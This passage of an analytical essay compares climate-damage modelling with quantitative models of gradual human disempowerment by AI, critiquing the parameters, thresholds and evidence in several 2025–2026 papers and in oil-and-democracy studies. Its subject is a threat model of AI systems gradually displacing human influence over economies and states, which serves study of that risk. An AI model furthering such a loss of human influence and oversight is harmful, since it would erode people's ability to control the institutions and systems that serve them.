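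The $190 estimate did not last long as federal policy. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the Interagency Working Group and withdrew its estimates. On 5 May 2025, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) confirmed that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate of the harm from greenhouse gases. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that agencies may put a dollar value on climate damage only where a law plainly requires it. The guidance says such cases will be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

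The EPA applied the new policy in June 2025, when it proposed to repeal carbon limits for power plants. Its cost-benefit analysis assigned no dollar value to the additional climate damage, as Chemnick (2025) describes in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the agency revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, on which it had based its emissions limits. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) found in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the agency relied on legal arguments and did not dispute the science.

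Jeffrey Clark's May memo argued that the calculation involved too many uncertainties, including whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped create the official carbon price, told Friedman of the *New York Times* that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy. Clark was right that the estimates are very uncertain, but the true cost could be higher as well as lower. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports on a scientific review that concluded economists have substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon. Leaving climate damage out sets its cost at zero, and neither the weather regressions nor Pindyck's critique gives zero as a best estimate.

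## How models of AI-driven disempowerment set their couplings, 2025 to 2026

Climate economists can at least measure the effects of the first degree or so of warming. Researchers who study how AI might erode human influence have less data. Most of them start from the same account, which has no equations, and most of the numbers in the models that followed are assumptions.

### Loops between economy, culture and state

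*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. About 60% of US output is paid to workers, soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI takes over the work, these systems can run without people, and votes and purchases also lose much of their influence.

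They describe an influence in each direction between every two of the three systems, six in all. Several of these can combine into a loop:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, so more income goes to profits and less to wages.
2. The government collects more of its tax from AI profits and less from citizens, which gives it less reason to listen to them.
3. The firms spend some of their new wealth on lobbying, advertising and media.
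4. Friendlier laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more workers.

Remedies such as taxing AI to pay people an income can backfire. People can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical evidence. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes. These cases make the direction of each influence plausible, but the paper gives no coupling strengths. The only future path it plots is economic, with wages rising and then collapsing shortly before full automation. It leaves the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised to future research.

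Systems can be "mutually reinforcing" whether their couplings are weak or strong, but the total loss of human influence depends heavily on coupling strength. Suppose each of three systems passes a fraction c of any loss of human influence, including loss passed to it, to each of the other two. If c is below 0.5, the total loss is the initial loss divided by 1 − 2c. The loops add a quarter to the initial loss when c is 0.1 and multiply it by five when c is 0.4. When c is 0.5 or above, the loss keeps growing until no influence is left.

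### Forces that push the other way

Unlike a sudden takeover, a gradual loss leaves time to react. Voters and officials would see the early stages, learn how the process works and have strong reasons to stop it, perhaps with the help of AI. Even if wages fall, the profits go to people as long as people own the machines, and governments can tax and redistribute them. This is a better argument against the disempowerment of everyone than against a few owners and officials ending up with most of the power.

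Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. They also point out that redistribution relies on a government that still responds to its citizens. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people react before they lose the means to do so. A model needs one number for how fast people react and another for how fast they lose those means, and neither speed has been observed.

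In a broader objection, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios contain only positive feedback, which reinforces the danger, and no negative feedback to slow it. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe almost unopposed. He would add several social mechanisms, including political mobilisation and the reactions against it, differences between countries, and people's resistance to being pushed. He also stresses that people act on what they believe is coming. Fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

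Jedlička is right that conflict is largely missing, but he overstates the point about feedback. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether the state, the market and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that such checks can fail. Jedlička's list is also hard for a modeller to use because the items on it could have opposite effects. Mobilisation could slow the loss of influence, but lock-in could make it permanent. He gives good reasons to add terms to a model, but doesn't settle how strong they are or, in some cases, whether they help or hurt.

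### Two equations for skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a calibrated model, but it covers the narrower problem of people losing the skills they hand over to machines. In its model, a better AI destabilises human skill. The title refers to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

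H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. If everyone delegates equally, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation describes learning and forgetting. People learn at a rate α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. People forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate.

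The second equation describes adoption. People delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the difference. They also copy one another, and δ sets the strength of that social pressure.

For any K below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Once K reaches 1, only the second outcome is stable.

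### One observation for each forgetting rate

Park and colleagues estimated β from four published studies, using one loss and one period of exposure from each:

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

The table gives the studies' results as they report them. The last column follows from the formula.

| Skill | Loss | Exposure | β | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided exams after using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
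| Detecting growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 35 weeks |
| Spatial memory with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

A curve with one free parameter can always be fitted exactly to one observation, so the four fits do not test the equation. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the equation's ability to describe four very different skills, but almost any equation with an adjustable rate could do the same.

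Park and colleagues also converted two of the four losses from other statistics. The GPS study found a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which they translate into a loss of about 30%. For aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot. That works only if nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks and those who failed have lost the skill completely.

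They report that β varies by a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, but the first number is per month and the second is per session. Per month, the colonoscopy rate is about 43 times the aviation rate, and the students' rate would be about 100 times the aviation rate if they had one session a week.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

Park and colleagues' main result is that human skill collapses in their simulation when AI capability, K, exceeds about 0.85. They simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with small random disturbances and an AI failure in 5% of the steps, and ran the simulation 50 times at each of 50 values of K. They took the threshold to be the value of K at which average skill falls fastest.

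| AI capability K | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The simulation uses a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, and the forgetting rate matches none of the four estimates. Park and colleagues set the AI's scope, the share of professional cognitive tasks it can perform, at 0.7 and social pressure at 0.5. They say these values reflect current AI and "moderate peer effects", but neither comes from a measurement. Neither published equation includes scope, so readers cannot work out from them how it affects the result.

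In the equations without noise or AI failures, social pressure would move even perfect experts toward full dependence from the start when K is 0.9. The sensitivity γ is also 0.5, so delegation grows whenever K + D exceeds H. Since H can never be above 1, people who delegate more than 1 − K of their tasks will go on to delegate everything, however skilled they are. At a K of 0.9 that limit is 10%, and the simulated people start out delegating about 10%.

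The starting level of skill also matters. The simulation starts with H at about 0.8, and solving the two equations from there, again without noise, failures or scope, gives a collapse once K passes about 0.75. If H starts at 0.9, the collapse begins once K passes about 0.81. Park and colleagues report that people who start at 0.95 and delegate only 2% keep nearly all their skill at any K below 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on how skilled and independent people are when the AI arrives, as well as on how good the AI is.

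### What should be visible by now

Park and colleagues measure K by dividing an AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1, and averaging the ratios across four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. K is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025). A less favourable reading of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its value to 0.83.

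On this index, AI reached the threshold in 2023 and has since moved well past it. At 0.95, the simulated people end up with less than a twentieth of full capability. In medicine, GPT-4 already scored 1.00, the level at which full dependence is the only stable outcome in the model. If exam scores are a fair measure of K, doctors' unaided knowledge should therefore have been declining for more than three years.

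How far skill falls depends on the forgetting rate. Someone who had delegated since March 2023 as heavily as the people in the four studies would by now have lost about 97% of the skill at the colonoscopy rate, 34% at the GPS rate and 8% at the aviation rate. An almost total loss across a profession would be hard to overlook, and Park and colleagues cite nothing like it, but a loss of 8% could easily go unnoticed.

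They have a partial defence. They treat their values of K as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate what AI can do at work. Delegation also takes time to spread. But a step in the simulation has no fixed length. If it is a week, the 200 steps last less than four years and the collapse should be well under way. If it is a month, they last almost 17 years. Without a length for the step, the absence of a collapse so far isn't strong evidence against the model, nor would a collapse in ten years be strong evidence for it.

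Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test. In their abstract, they are less cautious and present the findings as "quantitative foundations" for governing AI.

### Changing the numbers and changing the equations

The main argument for the threshold is that it appears at every parameter value Park and colleagues tried. When they varied forgetting, learning, social pressure, scope and adoption sensitivity one at a time, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. They tested no forgetting rate below 0.01, which excludes the rate for aviation. They note that the published ranges come from an earlier set of runs with different baseline values.

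These runs are a useful test of robustness to parameters, but they all keep the same two equations, so they don't test robustness to the form of those equations. For example, one assumption is that people learn faster if they already have skill. An equally simple alternative is that they learn in proportion to how much they have left to learn, which replaces (H + ε)(1 − H) with (1 − H). With either assumption, practice builds skill and disuse destroys it. The table shows how much skill remains in the long run if people keep delegation at a fixed level, using the simulation's learning and forgetting rates.

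| Share of tasks delegated | Skill left, original equation | Skill left, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The two versions give almost the same result at 20% delegation, where an experiment could most easily compare them. At 80%, one leaves almost no skill and the other leaves more than a quarter. The alternative never produces a sudden collapse at a fixed level of delegation, whatever the learning and forgetting rates. Runaway delegation is still possible under the alternative, because it comes from the second equation.

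The second equation has no term that makes people delegate less when they notice their skills fading. Jedlička finds this kind of negative feedback missing. It exists in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots fly by hand more often. Park and colleagues cite this as a precedent and simulate similar rules, but they impose the rules from outside. With K at 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, though it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, people need to do 40% of tasks without AI.

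They also tested the argument that delegation frees people to become better at something else. In a version with two skills, people who move their time to the second skill gain slightly overall, but only until AI becomes good at that skill too.

Their equation only weakly supports their claim that the loss is practically irreversible. They write that if people lost all their skill and then stopped using AI, they would need about 2,000 time units to get back to half. Solving the equation with their own values gives about 92. Their figure is 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at zero skill, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere they report a recovery time of 77.8 units. Recovery also takes about as long as the loss, since at the simulation's forgetting rate, the skill of people who delegate everything takes about 92 steps to fall from 0.8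 to 0.05. Full dependence can still last in the model, but because people go on delegating rather than because relearning would take centuries.

### Test scores in 15 countries

The broadest evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues used 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and used each country's internet use as the measure of its delegation. With only three parameters shared by all countries, their equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation. Scores fell more steeply in countries with high internet use, such as Finland and Sweden, and rose modestly in Indonesia and Turkey, where internet use was lower.

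They compared this with straight lines and exponential curves, which fit slightly better but use 30 and 16 parameters respectively. Their equation scores 521 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), against 541 for the lines and 547 for the curves. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises extra parameters. They also fitted the models to the OECD average alone, with two parameters each. Their equation fit best, though only slightly better than an S-shaped decline.

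The data do show this pattern, and a model with a few shared rates can be more informative than a separate line for each country. But three parameters is probably an undercount. The equation alone would give higher scores to countries with less internet use, yet Indonesian pupils scored far below Finnish ones in 2003. The curves must start from each country's own scores, which adds 15 numbers taken from the data. Counting those as parameters would add about 69 to the BIC and put the equation in last place.

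The OECD average fell 28 points, from 500 to 472, and 17 of those points were lost between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues reply that the decline began earlier, but accept that they cannot show what caused it.

Even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about the threshold. The fit covered only the first equation, with internet use in place of delegation, so it did not involve K, social pressure or adoption sensitivity. The data also end before chatbots became common in schools.

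### Collapse without a threshold

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model a loop that also involves AI training. People who rely on AI think less, so they write less that is worth learning from. AI models then train on poorer data, much of it produced by other AI. The variables are human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M, and u is the share of thinking that people hand over:

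dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

A is AI-generated content, which is proportional to uM, and S is synthetic noise in the training data, which is proportional to A. The three r terms stand for outside help such as education and data curation.

Wu and colleagues measured none of their model's twelve parameters and do not give the values they used in their simulations. They call the model conceptual and say they did not validate it. They still report a critical level of reliance, beyond which a healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to a degenerate one.

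For any fixed u above zero, the equations are linear and have one equilibrium, which is always stable, so that claim does not follow from them. Without outside help, human cognition settles at (a/b) × (1 − u)/u. This is 4 times a/b when people hand over 20% of their thinking, equal to a/b at 50%, and a quarter of a/b at 80%. The decline is large but smooth. Wu and colleagues place the threshold in their chart where the slope of data quality changes fastest, but a smooth curve can have such a point without any change of regime.

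### A wage decline put in by hand

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, measures human economic power as the human share of all labour income, where AI also counts as labour. He assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work:

human wage = w₀ × e^(−λL)

L is the share of work done by AI, and λ sets how fast human wages fall from their starting level, w₀, as L grows. AI's wage rises towards a maximum, w∞. Stiefenhofer gives no value for λ. If w₀ and w∞ are both 1 and AI does half the work, humans keep 61% of labour income when λ is 1 and 8% when λ is 5.

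The fall in human power comes from the wage equation he added, together with an AI wage that stays well above zero, although he presents it as a result of his production function. That function is Cobb-Douglas, so each input earns a fixed share of output in a competitive market, and the human share of labour income would stay the same however much AI labour firms added. He also writes that w∞ typically approaches zero. In that case AI would earn almost nothing, and humans would keep nearly all labour income for as long as they did any work.

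### Borrowed rates of institutional decay

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds on Kulveit and colleagues' argument and models the ability of public institutions to question AI decisions. In the model, this ability shrinks each year by 8% times the share of decisions delegated to AI, and by another 9% if it goes unused.

Sahoo borrows both rates from research on outsourcing, privatisation, organisational memory and individual skill, but the sources sometimes fit poorly. For a skill loss of 10 to 20% a month, he cites a 2009 article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. His own data suggest a slower decline. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or 2.8% a year. Spending is only a rough proxy for capacity, and his categories are hard to interpret.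 He also puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending before the crisis, even though the federal budget was already in the trillions.

Sahoo finds that capacity passes a point of no return after 8 to 50 years, depending on the rates, and presents the unchanging endpoint as evidence of robustness. But the equation has no term for recovery, so capacity can never rise and any positive rates would lead to the same endpoint. He also describes decline spreading between the economy, politics and culture, but the equations contain only one kind of capacity and no couplings between the three.

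### Measured, borrowed and assumed

In this section, a parameter counts as measured if researchers fitted it to observations of the thing it describes, borrowed if they took it from studies of something else, and assumed if they chose it themselves.

| Model | Measured | Borrowed | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Forgetting in four skills, one observation each | Rates fitted to test scores, with internet use in place of AI | Learning and forgetting rates in the simulation, scope, social pressure, adoption sensitivity |
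| Wu and colleagues | None | None | All twelve |
| Stiefenhofer | None | None | Speed of the wage decline, highest AI wage |
| Sahoo | None | Two rates of decay | How attention and lost capacity drive delegation |

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, says several decisive parameters in its 2026 model rest on weak proxies and broad arguments. Epoch AI describes GATE, its 2025 model of automation and economic growth, as an integrated assessment model, but GATE has no variable for human influence over the state or culture, so it has no disempowerment couplings to calibrate.

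The measured entries all describe individuals losing a skill. None describes how a loss of human influence in one system changes another, which is the evidence needed to model the loops between economy, culture and state. Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting such evidence by tracking AI's share of output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how well democratic processes still affect outcomes, and how changes in one area affect the others. For some years these records would cover only small changes.

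## Applying the climate lessons to a coupling between income and political influence

In the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, governments listen less to citizens once wages make up a smaller share of national income. To model that step, we need to estimate how much political influence ordinary people lose as that share falls. Climate economists made similar estimates by adding up separate components, comparing places, surveying experts and running regressions on past changes. A modeller can try all four methods here.

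### A calibration point with invented numbers

Suppose that a 10% fall in labour's share costs people 2% of the political influence they have today. Both numbers are invented. If labour's share starts at 60% of income, a 10% fall takes it to 54% and an 80% fall takes it to 12%. With an exponent of n, the loss is

loss of influence = 2% × (fall in labour's share / 10%)^n

| Fall in labour's share | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 2 |
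|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 32% |
| 80% | 16% | 45% | 100% |

With an exponent of 2, people lose all their influence once labour's share has fallen by 71%, whereas with an exponent of 1 they would still have most of it after an 80% fall. A good method therefore has to provide evidence on the exponent as well as on the 2%.

### Adding up what states need from people

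Kulveit and colleagues name three things that governments now get from people and could get from AI: tax revenue, security forces, and the work of writing, interpreting and enforcing laws. To build a component account, a modeler would give each a weight and estimate how much of it AI takes over, much as Nordhaus went through the national accounts industry by industry.

Suppose that taxes account for 40% of people's influence, security forces for 40% and the law for 20%. Suppose also that AI removes three quarters of the government's dependence on people for taxes and half of its dependence in the other two areas. With these invented figures, the losses add up to 60% of people's influence.

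Adding them up assumes that the three work separately, which is doubtful. A government that no longer needs taxpayers may still be careful if its soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. If people's influence depends only on their strongest remaining hold on the government, the loss is 50%. But a court ruling restrains a government only if officials and police carry it out. If all three are needed together and the remaining fractions multiply, the loss is 94%. The loss is therefore 50, 60 or 94% depending on how the same inputs are combined, and listing the components doesn't show which rule is right.

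Labour's share is also only a rough guide to two of the components. Soldiers' power to refuse orders depends on whether the army needs them, and their wages are a tiny part of national income. A country could automate its offices and keep a human army, or do the reverse. Labour's share would then stand in for several different changes, as temperature does in DICE.

### States that live on oil

Oil lets a government fund itself without taxing workers, so oil states are the closest thing to a natural experiment on this coupling. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to relate each state's score on a 0–10 democracy scale to its fuel exports as a share of output five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, the state's earlier democracy score and the year.

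Reliance on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lower a state's score by 1.5 points. Farm exports did not have this effect. Ross points out that farming employs more people and brings the state less money, which fits the idea that governments respond to those they depend on.

Ross's coefficient implies that fuel exports in such a state equal about 43% of output. Turning this result into a calibration point requires assuming that oil pays no wages, that labour gets 60% of the rest of output, and that the democracy scale measures influence. Labour's share of the whole economy is then 34%, which is 43% lower than it would be without oil. This fall corresponds to a loss of influence equal to 15% of the scale. The table extends this point, and two others from the same study, to an 80% fall in labour's share.

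| Version of Ross's regression | Loss at a 43% fall | Loss at 80%, exponent 1 | Loss at 80%, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, after five years | 15% | 28% | 52% |
| With controls for the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa, after five years | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| With one-year lags, in the long run | 32% | 60% | 100% |

The last row is higher because that version carries 89% of each year's score over to the next, so small yearly losses build up. Ross also ran a version that gives every country its own baseline, in which the effect of oil was not statistically significant. The same data set can therefore support estimates ranging from no detectable loss to a total loss.

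The study provides little evidence about the exponent. Its regression assumes a straight line between oil's share of output and the democracy score. Ross found that an extra barrel does more harm to democracy where oil is scarce than where it is plentiful, but he attributes this apparent flattening of the curve to using the logarithm of income and to measuring oil as a share of an economy that oil itself enlarges.

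It does offer a check on component accounts. If oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary, adding taxes to the regression should shrink the effect of oil, and it does, by 17%. Adding government consumption shrinks it by 7%, adding military spending shrinks it by 6%, and adding the overall size of government does not change it. These figures come from different samples and partly overlap, so they cannot be added together. Most of the effect remains unexplained, and a modeller who counted only the known components could miss most of the loss.

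### A coupling that changed around 1980

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier results may reflect lasting differences between countries that have nothing to do with oil. They compared each country with itself over time, using records going back to 1800. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries.

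Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear effect on democracy before the late 1970s and a strong negative one afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

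Andersen and Ross's explanation is that a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the late 1960s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. One study they cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation without better data on nationalisation.

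If they are right, a researcher who had measured the coupling perfectly in 1970 would have found almost none, and that finding would soon have been out of date. The strength of the coupling depended on who received the money. Profits from AI might go mainly to private companies, as oil profits once did, or governments might collect most of them, in which case the oil record after 1980 is a better guide.

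The size of the later effect is also uncertain. In one of their models, a rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers democracy over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Nobody knows the exact year, and it probably differed between countries.

The objection to the country-by-country comparison matters even more for AI. Oil's harm to democracy is visible only when oil states are compared with countries without oil. Most oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, which makes oil look harmless, but countries without oil became more democratic much faster. If AI lowers labour's share of income everywhere at about the same time, researchers will have no unaffected countries to use for comparison. They could still compare fast adopters with slow ones, but those countries will differ in many other ways.

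### Taxes and existing democracies

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, tested a measure closer to the coupling than oil income, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes other than those on natural resources. Governments that relied more on these taxes were more democratic in every version of the analysis, and the result was statistically significant in most. In the 2018 journal article of the same title, they conclude that the relationship is long-term and driven mainly by the make-up of government revenue.

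A tax on an AI company's profits would count as an ordinary tax in this data. The measure is the same for a government that taxes 50 million workers and one that gets the same sum from five companies. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a shift from the first to the second, so even the best-matched study does not test their concern.

Oil states are also better evidence about people who never gained influence than about people who lost it. Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. This could mean that established democracies can withstand a fall in labour's share. It seems at least as plausible that these three countries have not been tested, because oil never replaced most of their taxpayers and workers,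 so their governments still depended on a large working population.

Other studies disagree about whether oil affects democracy at all. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled earlier results and found a negative link that varies widely between regions. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. Research described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. The balance of evidence favours some harm in autocracies since about 1980, but it does not support a single estimate for every country.

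### What to ask experts

Experts could in principle account for everything that the evidence from oil leaves out, such as automated police, but the questions to ask them are hard to write. An appendix to the National Academies review suggests checking whether a clairvoyant could give the true answer to each question without asking what it means.

An expert who rejects the model cannot give a sensible answer to "What is the exponent?", because the exponent exists only inside the model. "How much influence will people lose?" is also a poor question, because people measure influence in different ways. A better question would be, "If labour's share of a country's income stays below 30% for five years, how likely is its democracy score to fall by at least two points in the following ten years?"

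The modeller would then look for couplings that reproduce the answers. Asking the same question for shares of 45, 30 and 15% would also give some evidence about the exponent. Howard and Sylvan's 2015 question about damages covered only one temperature.

The expert panel can be small. According to the National Academies appendix, many studies interview 5 to 15 people, and there is some evidence that more than about 10 add little. Interviewers can reduce overconfidence by asking for extreme values first, then asking what would have to happen for the true value to fall outside them. For this coupling, the panel should include both political scientists who believe that oil harms democracy and those who doubt it.

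Interviews still only collect what people already know. According to the appendix, informed judgement about some quantities may be impossible or may give ranges too wide to use. If a panel's answers for a 15% labour share ran from almost no loss to almost total loss, the modeller should publish that range rather than an average.

### Past changes in labour's share

A regression on past changes would not rely on evidence from oil or on opinion, but labour's share of income has changed very little. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable in the United States for over a century. With the invented numbers above, a fall from 60 to 57% of income removes between 0.5 and 1% of influence, depending on the exponent. The democracy scale that Ross used has steps of half a point, or 5% of its length, so it would not register a loss that small in one country.

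Some countries have had larger swings in labour's share, and pooling many countries would make small effects easier to detect. But wars, financial crises and the rise or fall of trade unions can change both wages and politics, so the regression would have to separate their direct political effects from any effect they have by changing labour's share.

Studies also differ on how long the link between taxes and democracy lasts. Ross found that it disappears within two or three years, whereas the 2018 article by Prichard, Salardi and Segal describes a long-term relationship. For a forecast, this is like the difference between a level effect and a growth effect. If a lower labour share reduces people's influence by 2% once, they keep 98% of it, but if it does so every year, they lose a third after 20 years.

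### Closing the loop

The discussion so far covers only how income affects political influence. Kulveit and colleagues also expect lost political influence to cause further economic losses, for example because governments stop protecting workers or redistributing income.

Let E be the share of their economic power that ordinary people lose and P the share of their political influence that they lose. AI causes an initial economic loss of 0.2. Political loss is a times economic loss, and each unit of political loss adds b to the economic loss:

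P = aE

E = 0.2 + bP

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

E = 0.2 / (1 − ab)

| a and b | Economic loss | Political loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% |

In the last row the formula gives 105%, so the economic loss is total. Raising each coupling by 12.5%, from 0.8 to 0.9, turns a loss of about half into a total one. In DICE, raising the damage coefficient by 12.5% increases the loss at 3 °C from 3.12% to 3.51%. DICE also has a feedback loop, but it limits the damage, because lost output lowers emissions and slightly reduces warming.

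The exponent can matter even more inside the feedback loop. At the invented calibration point, a 10% economic loss reduces influence by 2% whatever the exponent. If b is 0.8, an initial economic loss of 20% grows to 24% with an exponent of 1 and to 27% with an exponent of 1.5. With an exponent of 2, the economic and political losses keep increasing each other until nothing is left. If b is 0.6 instead, the economic loss with an exponent of 2 stops at 33%.

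The loop also makes the couplings harder to estimate. Suppose that a and b are both really 0.5, and that independent shocks of equal size hit people's income and their influence. A simple regression of influence on income would give

(a + b) / (1 + b²) = 0.8

because it also picks up the effect of influence on income. A regression in the other direction gives 0.8 too. A modeller who put both estimates into the loop would forecast an economic loss of 56% when the true figure is 27%.

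So far the equations contain no resistance. Suppose that people react to economic losses, for example by voting for redistribution, and that this removes r for every unit of loss. The total is then

E = 0.2 / (1 + r − ab)

With both couplings at 0.9, an r of 0.2 cuts the loss from 100% to 51%. A fairly weak response therefore reduces the loss as much as lowering both couplings from 0.9 to a little under 0.8. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that r shrinks as people lose influence, which a constant r leaves out. But a model with no response simply assumes that the main objection is wrong.

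### Working rules

The climate record suggests six rules for anyone who builds a model of this kind.

1. **State the range of the evidence.** The oil calibration covers falls in labour's share of up to about 43%, in states that still needed human soldiers and officials. A forecast for an 80% fall should say so next to the number. Barrage and Nordhaus gave a range for DICE-2023, though its standard runs go beyond it.

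2. **Vary the equations as well as the coefficients.** Park and colleagues varied their coefficients one at a time but kept the same two equations. A different structure can reverse a result. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, extends an earlier model of competition between elites and citizens from two players to many. With two players, competition can keep power balanced. In a large enough society, the same competition leaves power in the hands of a few.

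3. **Show judgemental additions separately.** Oil does not replace soldiers, so a modeller may want to add something for automated armies. If the oil evidence gives 15% and judgement adds 10%, readers should see both numbers, as they can with the parts of the 3.12% in DICE-2023.

4. **Count independent sources.** Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, and Prichard and colleagues used some of it too. Many studies also share the same democracy index. By the formula used earlier for climate studies, 29 studies with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones.

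5. **Ask experts about outcomes, and run the model separately for each expert.** Suppose one expert's answers imply couplings of 0.7 and another's imply 0.9. Averaging the couplings gives an economic loss of 56%. Running the model twice gives 39% and 100%, and so reveals a disagreement about whether people keep most of their economic power or none of it.

6. **Report which couplings reverse the conclusion.** In the loop above, the economic loss is total only if the two couplings multiplied together come to at least 0.8 (0.9 and 0.9, for example, or 0.85 and 0.95) and people hardly respond. That statement is more useful than any single forecast from the model, because readers can judge for themselves whether those conditions are likely.

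### The case for building no model

One could conclude from these difficulties that nobody should build such a model. Pindyck's complaint about climate models applies more strongly here, since DICE at least has some data at low warming. People might also cite a published threshold, such as the 0.85 of Park and colleagues, without its caveats. A model with weak couplings could also do harm if it led governments to believe they had decades to spare.

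Some useful policies don't require an estimate of how strong the coupling is. Its direction is reason enough to keep records of how responsive governments are, or to be cautious about automating a police force.

One reply is that people who refuse to write down a coupling still use one. A finance ministry that considers only jobs and tax receipts when it plans for automation has in effect set the political coupling to zero. Metcalf and Stock made the same point about agencies that declined to price carbon. The argument is weaker here, though, because those agencies were legally bound to choose a number, whereas a government can discuss the political effects of automation without a coefficient.

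A better reply is that even a very small model can correct mistakes in reasoning. Two lines of algebra show that the product of the couplings matters more than either one alone, that a modest response can prevent a collapse, and that evidence from small changes barely narrows the range of plausible outcomes. Even Pindyck valued DICE as a teaching tool.

This supports small models that readers can work through by hand, but not a large simulation that produces a date for the loss of human influence, because the extra equations would add couplings that nobody has measured. On present evidence, a modeller should publish conditions and ranges without a central forecast.

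### Where climate is a poor guide

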